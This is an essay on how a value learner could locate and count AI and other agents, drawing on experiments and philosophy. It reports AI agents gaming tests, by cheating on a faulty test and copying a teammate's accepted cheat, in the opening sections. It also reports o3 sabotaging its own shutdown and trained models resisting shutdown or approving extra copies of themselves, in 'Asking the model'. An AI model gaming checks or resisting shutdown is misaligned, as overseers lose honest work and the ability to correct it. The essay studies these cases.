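AI systems increasingly work in teams, and what researchers find can depend on whether they examine one agent or the whole team. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so any correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, while a cheating agent broke the rule to pass.

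In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, the record labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

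The model's parameters were the same in every row. If choice probability is proportional to exp(utility), the lone agents appear to prefer obeying the rule by ln(93/7) = 2.59, while the agents that saw an accepted cheat appear to prefer cheating by ln(94/6) = 2.75. A value learner that studied lone agents would therefore get the sign of the preference wrong for agents in such a team.

The agents may have wanted to pass all along and learned from the record how to do it. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, which gives this explanation some support. But approval also mattered. When lone agents had no example but read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team with an empty record and no such sentence. In another experiment, adding a line saying that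 an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

The tendency to cheat partly depended on what stayed in the agent's context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. A learner that treats the whole conversation as the agent will therefore find a lasting tendency that it would largely miss if it treated only the model as the agent.

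Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the figures don't show how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

Many agents can also behave alike without influencing one another. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, mention a Chicago race in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks seem to flock as they float down a river. They argue that whether a group is a swarm depends on the process behind its behaviour, not on the behaviour alone. Vaid's agents did influence one another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In separate teams of 7 and 256 with empty records, only 2 of 314 agents cheated,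 so team size alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Three methods applied to the swarm

I extrapolated how the goal-based, causal and blanket methods would treat the swarm from their definitions and Vaid's figures. Vaid didn't test any method for locating agents.

A learner can apply MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score by treating each submission as a choice between cheating and obeying the rule. A lone agent scores 0.44 because it usually obeys, and an agent that has seen an accepted cheat scores 0.47 because it usually cheats. If the learner pools equal numbers of both, about half of the submissions are cheats and the score drops almost to zero. A goal such as "do what the system accepts" might explain both groups, but only if it is among the learner's candidate goals. A team of 16 agents that have all seen the cheat would score about 7.5 in total, simply because it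 makes 16 decisions.

The sentence about acceptance comes close to Kenton and colleagues' test, since agents learned from it what would happen to code that passed. A stricter version would change that consequence, for example by discarding accepted code that broke the rule and telling the agents so. Each submission got its own label, so the procedure would probably find a separate agent behind each one. If the team received a single score that every agent tried to raise, the agents would share a utility and the procedure would merge them, just as it merges the human and the robot. The procedure could therefore count the same 256 programs as 256 agents or as one, depending on how their work was scored.

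Markov blankets would give boundaries at several levels. In half of the large networks, the agents occupied a 16 by 16 grid and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Once a learner knows all the code and messages going into and out of one agent, it can learn nothing more from the rest of the network about what happens inside that agent. The same is true of a group of seven, made up of an agent and its neighbours, once the learner knows everything that passes between the group and the 12 agents around it. The statistics give no reason to choose the smaller boundary over the larger one.

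Even these blankets exist only if the learner already knows which model the agents run and which problem they are solving. Otherwise, if an agent at one end of the network cheats, that is evidence about how an agent at the other end will behave, because both run the same model. The two agents' behavior is not independent even when the learner knows every message between them.

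## What happens when software is copied?

A value learner can usually treat one human body as one agent, because a person's memories, desires and actions stay together in that body. Software isn't tied to one machine in the same way. The same program can run on a thousand machines at once, and an engineer can pause it, move the saved file to another country and resume it days later. Two copies can start out identical and then diverge as each collects memories that the other lacks. Engineers can also edit a system piece by piece until little of the original remains.

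Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask how the law could tell which AI agent did something. They point out that copying an AI can mean copying only its *weights* (the model's parameters), the weights and the standing instructions, or both of these and the conversation so far.

Kulveit thinks plants are a better guide than people to copied software. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), he describes a grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical aspens growing from one root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the others standing, so each tree is an individual in one sense, but the whole grove is also an individual in another sense, because the trees share their roots and genes.

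As in the swarm of AI agents, one copy's behaviour is evidence about the others, whether or not they are the same agent. It is harder for a value learner to decide how many times to count a preference that the copies share.

### Candidates in a deployed language model

Suppose a company offers a language model as an assistant to millions of people. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the research on such systems presupposes some way of counting them but lacks a framework for doing so. The table lists four candidates from the philosophical literature for what to count. The other two columns are extrapolations from how inverse reinforcement learning uses actions and preferences.

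| Candidate system | What counts as its action | What counts as its preference |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Any reply the model gives to anyone | A tendency common to all its conversations |
| A running instance, meaning particular hardware | Everything that hardware produces, often for many users at once | A tendency in that mixture of replies |
| One conversation | The replies in that conversation, whichever machines compute them | What those replies favour, including goals the user has set |
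| A character | The replies the model gives while playing that character | What the character favours wherever it appears |

If a user asks a language model to translate a letter, the model's replies in that conversation show a preference for translating it accurately. A learner that treats the weights as the agent would infer no preference about that letter, only a general tendency to do what users ask.

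The best argument for treating the weights as the agent is that they outlast every conversation and contain whatever produces the model's skills and habits. Kulveit thinks this is probably the most common view in AI safety, where people ask whether a model could copy itself out of a company's computers. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). Beckmann and Butlin list his reasons in *Where is the Mind?* (2026): the weights define an abstract function, they don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

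A value learner could treat the hardware as the agent, because hardware is concrete and matters if consciousness decides whose preferences count. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch sees only two plausible candidates for consciousness in these systems: the physical implementation of a model, and a single pass through the network, which produces one word or part of a word. But successive replies in a conversation may come from computers in New York, Texas and California, and each computer may be serving many other users. A value learner that pooled one machine's outputs would therefore mix unrelated goals.

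### What holds a conversation together

Birch also argues that no lasting individual exists in a conversation, because little connects one pass through the network to the next except the text and the similar weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model stores intermediate results for every earlier word and uses them to choose the next. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the 101st step uses 64,000 links to earlier steps (8 key-value heads × 80 layers × 100 steps), each carrying 128 numbers.

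Some of these stored results resemble intentions. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A signal for "rabbit" appeared inside the model before it wrote any of the line, and then helped steer the words towards that ending.

If the conversation in this example pauses and the same model resumes it on another machine, the model processes the text again and rebuilds almost exactly the same internal results, including "rabbit". A different model has to compute its own results, so if it took over after the words "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead.

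Chalmers's preferred candidate for the thing we talk to is a *thread*, the sequence of models that handle a conversation one after another, and a thread survives such a switch. This fits a user's experience of talking to one thing throughout. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind replaces another when the model changes, because the new model replaces all the old one's internal states. For a value learner, the difference between these views depends on where the preference is stored. A wish the user has typed will survive the switch, but a plan that was never written in the conversation may not.

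### The case for the character

A conversation may not have one stable set of preferences. Over a long exchange, a user can push a helpful assistant into a persona, which Chalmers calls Aura, that claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the agent might be the character, because characters have the most coherent values.

Beckmann and Butlin tested how a character persists in the model Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model had become a character called Aura and shifted the stored results for its earlier replies towards the ordinary assistant, without changing the text. They then asked the model ten times who it was. The unaltered version always answered "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always answered "language model". Across 12 other questions, the change lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (Aura).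 These results, which Beckmann and Butlin call preliminary, suggest that the character depends partly on internal states that a transcript doesn't show.

If characters are agents, a learner must still decide whether Aura in one conversation is the same agent as Aura in another. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who loses their account, starts again with the same model and coaxes Aura back. It seems natural to say that the user has partly recovered the old companion, even though the two Auras share no memories. Different users could also convince the two Auras of contradictory things, which Beckmann and Butlin compare to one person believing different things at different times.

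A change of character within a conversation could also be seen as either a new individual or the same one with a changed personality. The railway worker Phineas Gage's personality changed greatly after an iron rod went through his brain, yet most people would say he was still the same person. Like Gage, the new character keeps access to what came before. Kulveit adds that with enough training data, engineers could probably recreate a character on a different model, so even the weights may not be essential to it.

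### How stable are a model's preferences?

Experiments can show which of these candidates has preferences consistent enough to infer. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had two models choose between two tasks and fitted a utility to each task from the choices. They trained a probe to predict these utilities from the models' internal activity. On new tasks in a separate run, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The ordinary assistant's preferences therefore seem fairly stable across runs.

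Preferences change much more between characters. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil persona, the persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24. They also used the probe's signal to control choices between two tasks. Averaged over six personas, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time when they strengthened the signal for that task and weakened it for the other, and about 5% of the time when they did the reverse.

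The characters apparently share some of the mechanisms for valuing things, but not the values. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that the model had any preference independent of its persona. This weakens the case for treating the weights as the agent, at least for a learner that tries to infer a single utility function.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. In one subset, when the question gave no time horizon, 92% to 98% of answers stayed the same after the options were swapped. But across eight framings, such as making the decision-maker the head of a household, some models' preference for the long term shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed. A learner that studied one conversation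 might therefore mistake the effect of a framing for a lasting preference.

### One person and nine copies

An invented example shows how much the choice of candidate can matter. Nine delivery robots run identical copies of a program that wants a street open at night, and one resident wants it closed so that she can sleep. Suppose getting one's way is worth 1 to each of them and failing is worth 0. The counts below extrapolate from two theories that were not designed for this case.

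Oesterheld's sum treats every physical structure separately, so each robot counts. If we ignore the overlapping structures that include bits of the surrounding air, opening the street scores 9 and closing it scores 1. The sum also has a time index, so the same robot can want Monday's deliveries on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. Oesterheld considered making the index unnecessary by applying each structure's goal only to what happens after the structure exists. He decided against this because the past can depend on a present choice, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already filled a box according to a prediction of what you will choose.

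A learner that looks for programs may get a different result. Kosoy and Appel's test checks whether the universe runs a program, and its answer is the same if the program runs on one machine or on nine. If each running program counts once, the ratio is 1 to 1.

Both counts have awkward consequences. Under the first, the robots' owner could raise the score to 1,000 to 1 by buying 991 more robots, without anyone learning anything new about the program's preferences. Under the second, scrapping eight of the nine robots would not change the score.

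Small edits to the code can also change the second count. Suppose an engineer changes one irrelevant line in each robot's code, differently for each robot. If the learner identifies programs by their code, there are now nine programs and the count returns to 9 to 1. If it identifies them by how they would respond to every possible situation, the robots still count as one until an edit changes a response, even in a rare situation.

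Branching complicates the example further. Suppose the resident tells three of the robots that she can't sleep, and they come to agree with her. Counting physical structures now gives 6 to 4 in favor of opening the street. Counting programs gives the same result if each robot's memories are part of its program, because the nine robots' memories now differ.

In Kosoy's theory, however, memories are inputs, so all nine robots still run the same program. The three robots' behavior is therefore evidence of how the other six would respond to the same news. The program may prefer to make deliveries only when they don't disturb anyone, in which case its preferences don't conflict with the resident's.

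*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers another option, which is to count basic computations instead of individuals, because individuals are hard to tell apart when people can clone, fork or move them. If each robot's computer performed a third as many computations as the resident's brain, the result would be 3 to 1. But someone would still have to explain why computations matter. A company that ran every computation three times to catch errors would triple its robots' weight.

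### Shared and separate goals

Kenton and colleagues' causal test could count the robots as nine agents or as one, as it could with the swarm, though this is again an extrapolation. If each robot tries to maximise its own number of deliveries, the test finds nine agents, because making night deliveries count double for robot 5 changes only what robot 5 does. If all nine try to maximise their combined total, the test finds one agent.

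If the nine robots pursued a shared total, they would be one agent even if their code were completely different, because the test depends on what they pursue, not on whether they are copies. If each agent counts once, the robots outnumber the resident 9 to 1 when they have separate goals, but the count is 1 to 1 when they share a goal.

Copies can make the experiment hard to run, because the full procedure has to change one robot's decision rule while holding the others fixed. If all nine robots load their weights from one central file, editing that file changes all of them. The experimenter could give robot 5 its own file, but would then be testing eight copies and one different robot.

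Arbel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by thinking about punishment. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each is happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, punishing one won't deter the pair, so the law should treat them as one. They conclude that any useful way of counting AI agents has to follow the structure of their goals.

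Robots running identical code can have conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues discuss *indexical* goals, which an agent satisfies only by achieving them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If every robot's code contains the goal "keep my battery charged", the robots will compete for the last free charging point. A single ranking of outcomes for the whole program can't express this conflict, because robots 4 and 5 each want the charging point for themselves. Oesterheld's method can represent it, since the two robots occupy different cells.

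### Asking the model

Whether copies share a goal may depend on how much each cares about the others. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. Alternatively, the warning may simply have made the shutdown sound more serious.

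According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosophers Dung and Register have proposed that an AI's boundaries should reflect its concern for its own welfare, if it has any. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows how easily training can change what a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Each version of a model learned one answer from 1,200 dialogues, which contained no preferences or value judgments. They then asked the trained models about an identical deployment elsewhere, about shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to a substitute, and about making an extra copy that would serve no purpose.

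| What the model learned that "I" means | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
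| This running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The model versions that identified with their weights usually accepted shutdown if an identical copy would carry on, while those that identified with the running instance usually refused. Hao and Ho trained each version once and measured only its choices in hypothetical scenarios, so the results don't show what such models would do if they could really copy themselves.

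It is risky to let a model's own answers decide what counts as part of it, because whoever writes the training dialogues can largely determine those answers. The risk would be greater if the learner counted every copy separately. The versions trained to identify with their weights approved a useless extra copy of themselves about half the time, and each extra copy would make their preferences count for more.

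## Is there one right answer to where the agent is?

Nine delivery robots can count as nine agents or as one, depending on whether an observer goes by their hardware, their code or their goals. Abel and colleagues argue that no method could give the correct number, because whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's frame.

Abel and colleagues start from an account of agency that Xabier Barandiaran and two other researchers proposed in 2009. It says that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before testing for each of these properties, and that nothing in the system dictates the choice. They call the four choices together a frame.

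### Four properties, four choices

To ask whether something is an agent, we first have to say where its boundary is. Most agents have several plausible boundaries. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could include all the network's layers and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang showed that the optimal policy can change with the boundary. One might object that a different boundary simply picks out a different system. Abel and colleagues reply that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone, because the other three properties also depend on choices.

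They illustrate the source of action by comparing a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. The wall's fall seems to originate in the ball and its operator, whereas the flapping seems to originate in the bird. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could test this kind of difference, but the result depends on which variables the model includes. A model that includes the crane operator can trace the wall's fall to a decision outside the wall. But the bird's flapping also has outside causes, such as a cat that startled it, and a model that includes enough of them might make the bird look as passive as the wall.

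Goals are harder still to pin down, because every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to convince everyone that it is a rock. To separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, an observer needs a principle, such as preferring simple goals or keeping only those that help with prediction. Abel and colleagues point out that this principle comes from the observer.

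The last property, adaptation, depends on which changes in behaviour count. An observer can describe the same behaviour as a policy that changes or as one fixed rule that covers every case, as with the language model that fetched a key only when a locked door blocked its way. Earlier work by Abel and others proves that this is true of any policy.

The argument convincingly shows that each test needs a prior choice. Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. In physics, speed also depends on a choice of frame. A passenger walking forwards through a train may move at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, but a simple rule converts one speed into the other, and everyone agrees on whether the passenger reaches the door. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for frames of agency. They call their argument purely philosophical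 and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to future work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive power might help.

### What happens when a variable is missing

Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this conclusion for their own method. If a model omits something an agent values but includes the direct causes of that thing, the procedure labels those causes as the agent's utilities. If the model omits a decision, the procedure labels the decision's direct effects as decisions.

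In their example of a mouse on ice, suppose a researcher leaves the cheese, which is usually on the right, out of the model. The mouse still adjusts its direction when the floor becomes very slippery, and its position no longer affects anything else in the model. The procedure therefore labels being in the right-hand square as something the mouse values for its own sake. If the researcher instead leaves out the direction the mouse tries to go, the mouse's position becomes the decision, and a slip on the ice counts as something the mouse decided to do.

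Some of these models are better than others. If someone moves the cheese to the left, the model without cheese wrongly predicts that the mouse will keep heading right. But the full model could also be missing a variable. If the mouse only wants to stop being hungry, it might ignore the cheese when it has just eaten, and a model that includes hunger would show that the cheese is a means to an end. A better model can expose an omission, but no experiment on the variables already in a model can guarantee that nothing important is missing.

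Kenton and colleagues advise researchers to choose variables they know how to measure and change. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. The variables should also represent things "that we are concerned with", either because an agent could use them to influence the world or because they are valuable in themselves. This advice is sensible for an engineer studying a known program, but to follow it, a value learner would have to know roughly what matters to an agent before it had found the agent.

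### Is a goal something an observer can measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. Two accounts of a system's goals can both be valid if each predicts well in its own context.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system solves this problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A system's internals may also not be enough to determine its goal. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The mouse's goal is cheese partly because of the world around it.

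Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained a separate program to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly.

This negative result is weak evidence about agents. The researchers set the networks the task of sorting points, and it is unclear whether such a network has a goal in any interesting sense. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention that the result might be due to the kind of probe they used. Their probes took the networks' weights as input, while Gilg and colleagues used a language model's internal activity to predict which tasks the model would choose, and succeeded.

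Their broader point is sound, but many conclusions are still reliable. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, yet Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's with any sensible ruler. Similarly, a hungry mouse's exact score may depend on the model, but under every useful model the mouse is more interested in cheese than a stone is. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

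### One machine, many minds

Some researchers study the observer's freedom mathematically. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a programme for studying what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, without taking a position on whether a "true" agent needs something more. For example, a thermostat may not really want anything, but it is still worth explaining in what sense it behaves as though it did.

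Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give one precise version. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly and has to infer it from what it senses. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine, and adds a reward function for the machine to pursue. It is *consistent* if it passes two tests:

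- Whenever the machine receives an input, its new internal state must stand for exactly the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one.
- The machine's output must always be the best action, given its current belief and the reward function.

For example, suppose a device receives a signal, "left" or "right", at each step. It adds one to a count for each "right", subtracts one for each "left", and points right if the count is above zero and left otherwise. Suppose also that cheese is initially equally likely to be on either side, and that each signal is correct two times out of three. Each "right" then doubles the odds that the cheese is on the right, so a count of n can stand for odds of 2ⁿ to 1. Adding one to the count is then exactly the update Bayes' rule requires, and the device always points to the likelier side, or to one of the two sides if they are equally likely. It can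 therefore be consistently interpreted as looking for cheese.

The same device has other consistent interpretations:

| What the device supposedly believes about the signals | Its supposed goal | Its supposed belief, at a count of 2, that the cheese is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct two times in three | Point at the cheese | 80% |
| Correct nine times in ten | Point at the cheese | 98.8% |
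| Wrong two times in three | Point away from the cheese | 20% |

In the last row, each "right" halves the odds that the cheese is on the right, and the device points right to avoid it. All three rows will always predict the same behaviour. More data wouldn't help us choose between them, because we already know everything about how the device works.

If the signals are correct two times in three, only the first row gives the device accurate beliefs. But Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not necessarily correct. They contrast this with the original work on Friston's theory, which derives a system's supposed beliefs from its actual environment and so can't represent an agent whose model of the world is wrong. A value learner could rule out the second and third rows by assuming that agents are well informed, but it would then misread anyone who was mistaken.

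Their definition, too, has limits that matter for a value learner. It takes the machine and its inputs and outputs as given, and assumes that we know what happens inside it. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes approximate reasoners and so presumably people.

### Can anyone tell agents from non-agents?

McGregor and colleagues look only at a system's outward behaviour, but they assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an environment and a goal for which this behaviour is optimal. The goal is some event, and the observer interprets the system as trying to maximise the probability that the event happens at least once.

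Even this complete knowledge doesn't separate beliefs from goals. In one of their abstract examples, a woman sends a ship a message that has a 90% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the ship switches to channel A; otherwise it stays on channel B. She gets no reply and sends a second message on channel B. An observer who thinks she wants the second message to arrive will conclude she expects the ship to be on B. But if she only wants at least one message to get through, B is the right choice even though she is 90% sure the ship is on A, because a message on A could reach only a ship that had already received the first one.

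Optimal behaviour doesn't single out agents either, since every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and environment. The proof uses a contrived environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well.

Randomness can't reliably identify non-agents either, because whether a system's behavior is random depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose a program makes its choices with a random number generator. Its policy is random if the generator is part of the program, but a fixed rule if the generator is outside and its numbers count as inputs. For some goal, that fixed rule is the only optimal policy.

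This is why McGregor and colleagues, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that observers can distinguish agents from non-agents by starting from two predefined classes, as Orseau and colleagues do. The theorem rules out a simple test of whether a system's behaviour is optimal for any goal, but it doesn't rule out a graded comparison that gives contrived goals very little weight, as a preference for short descriptions does. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem a challenge that such methods would have to overcome. They also say that their own framework lacks a way to rank interpretations, and suspect that the limits on what real agents can compute might supply one.

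### Some frames are better than others

Ranking interpretations is central to Dennett's answer. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. One group of five cells, called a glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Predicting a grid of a million cells 400 steps ahead would take 400 million updates without using gliders, but someone who recognises a lone glider can immediately predict that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal. Gliders are not part of the game's rules, but they are real patterns because recognising them saves so much work. Beliefs and desires are real in the same sense, since they let us predict people without tracking their neurons.

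On this view, the observer decides whether to adopt a frame, but how useful it is remains a fact about the world. A frame that treats half of one person and half of another as one agent will predict very little. But Dennett also holds that if two interpretations predicted a system's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would make one of them correct. He thinks such ties are very unlikely for creatures as complicated as people, but the device with the count is simple enough to produce one.

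Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as containing a particular pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should translate the system's physical states into the pattern. This should exclude interpretations that need a long list of special cases. But the test doesn't separate the three readings of the device, because "2ⁿ", "9ⁿ" and "1 divided by 2ⁿ" are all very short.

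A different kind of realist would look for representations inside the system. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts theories that identify an AI's goals with patterns in its behaviour and theories that require real internal representations that the AI uses to calculate. He argues that theories requiring representations should also require some unity of purpose. This could exclude a collection of mechanisms that each pursue something different. Depending on how much unity the theory demands, it might also exclude some people with badly conflicting desires.

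*What realism about agents requires* (Sprevak, 2022) is another defence of realism, written in reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, who doubted that Markov blankets show where agents really end. Sprevak rejects the assumption that a real boundary must be the only one. People, nations, brain regions and cells can all count as agents, and their boundaries contain or cut across one another. He argues that the first step is to ask what sort of agent is meant. The answer brings in assumptions about which physical differences matter to an agent of that sort, but these aren't arbitrary, because they define the subject of the inquiry. Someone counting cells needs different assumptions from someone counting people, and both counts can be right.

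Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, agree that scientists have to choose where to draw a blanket, but add that an idealised model can approximately describe a real boundary without being literally true. In the same set of replies, van Es and Hipolito instead conclude that because the choice depends on scientists' interests, asking for the true boundary beyond what serves the research adds nothing. For example, to explain a baseball player's whole game, researchers have to include the other players and the score, and to explain his weekly leisure routine they would have to include much more.

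The two sides disagree about what makes a boundary real, but they agree that the right boundary depends on the question. For a value learner, this agreement matters more than the dispute. Comparing predictive power can eliminate most frames, but several may remain because each is best at predicting something different. For example, treating an ant colony as one agent helps predict where it will live, while treating the ants separately helps predict which of them will carry the others there.

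### Acting when several frames survive

A learner could average over the surviving frames, act only on conclusions they share, or choose one according to its purpose. An invented example shows the drawbacks of each option. A woman owns a bakery with several employees, and a value learner has to plan the bakery's Sundays. One frame treats the owner as the agent, and the other treats the bakery as the agent because its decisions come from the owner, the staff and the accounts together. Suppose the learner puts the preferences it infers in each frame on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives the owner's frame a weight of 60%.

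| Plan for Sunday | Owner | Bakery | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Open for half the day | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Open all day | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Averaging recommends half a day, which is a reasonable compromise. It uses all the available information and always gives an answer. But the units of utility are arbitrary, so the learner cannot tell from either candidate's behaviour whether the two scales match. If all the bakery's utilities were multiplied by three, the averages would be 0.60, 1.14 and 1.20, and the learner would keep the bakery open all day.

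The weights are just as troublesome, because both frames may be accurate. Kenton and colleagues, for example, found that an actor-critic program could be described as either one agent or two. A weight of 60% on the owner can then only mean that her preferences matter more than the bakery's, which is a moral judgment. If the frames were rival hypotheses, the weight could be the probability that she is the real agent, and evidence could inform it. The average also counts the owner twice, because she is part of the bakery.

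Acting only on shared conclusions avoids both problems, since the learner never has to compare one frame's utilities with another's. It works best for serious harms. Neither the owner nor the bakery wants a fire, so the learner can call the fire brigade without knowing which of them is the agent. But the two frames rank every pair of plans in the table differently, so the learner can't recommend any of them.

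Agreement also becomes rarer as the number of frames grows. If ten frames ranked two plans independently and at random, they would all agree in only one case in 512. Real frames overlap and would agree more often, but a single bad one, such as a frame that reverses the sign of every preference, could prevent agreement on any pair of plans. The learner would therefore have to screen its frames before looking for agreement.

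The learner would also need a rule for when the frames disagree. Doing nothing would favor the owner, because the bakery stays closed on Sunday unless someone plans to open it. If the learner asked for guidance instead, it would have to decide whether to ask the owner or hold a vote among the staff.

Choosing the agent by the learner's purpose gives clear answers and fits Sprevak's advice. If the owner bought the learner to help her live well, it should treat her as the agent, but if the bakery bought it to manage orders, the bakery's goals are a better guide. People usually handle such cases this way, and they don't need a theory of agency to do it. But someone has to supply the purpose, and doing so supplies much of the answer that the learner was supposed to find. An employer could abuse this by choosing a purpose that makes the firm the agent, so that the learner ignores what the staff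 want. A purpose designed around humans could also exclude an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Letting the learner choose the purpose would be worse. If its success depended on satisfying the preferences it had inferred, it would gain by choosing a frame that made them easy to satisfy. The best frame for the learner would be one in which the bakery prefers to do whatever it is already doing.

A cautious learner might combine these approaches by discarding frames that predict badly, requiring agreement before doing anything irreversible, and otherwise following a purpose that the people affected can see and challenge. Someone would still have to decide how badly a frame must predict to be discarded, and who counts as affected.

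### Whose preferences should count

Which systems are agents is a different question from whose preferences matter. The bakery might pass every test for agency. It may adapt to new prices, pursue profit and behave more predictably than anyone who works there. But that wouldn't mean that closing it would wrong the bakery itself, in addition to the people who depend on it. The patient with severe memory loss, on the other hand, matters despite failing Kenton and colleagues' test for agency.

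Someone who thinks only beings with feelings count morally can therefore give the bakery's goals no weight of their own without deciding whether the bakery is an agent, but someone who thinks any sufficiently coherent goal deserves respect has to decide. Data about the bakery's behaviour can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same predictions.

Agency can depend on the observer's frame without moral questions depending on it in the same way. Whether the patient is an agent may depend on which changes in behaviour an observer counts as adaptation, but it is much harder to believe that whether the patient is in pain depends on that choice. If pain is what matters, a learner that picks an unsuitable frame has made a mistake about the patient, even if the frame works well for predicting what happens on the ward.

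But the learner still has to find boundaries after the moral question is answered. Even if everyone agrees that it should serve the bakery's owner, it has to work out which of the bakery's decisions show what she wants. The shop may have opened every Sunday for a year because she enjoys the work, because her employees need the hours, or because her lease requires it.
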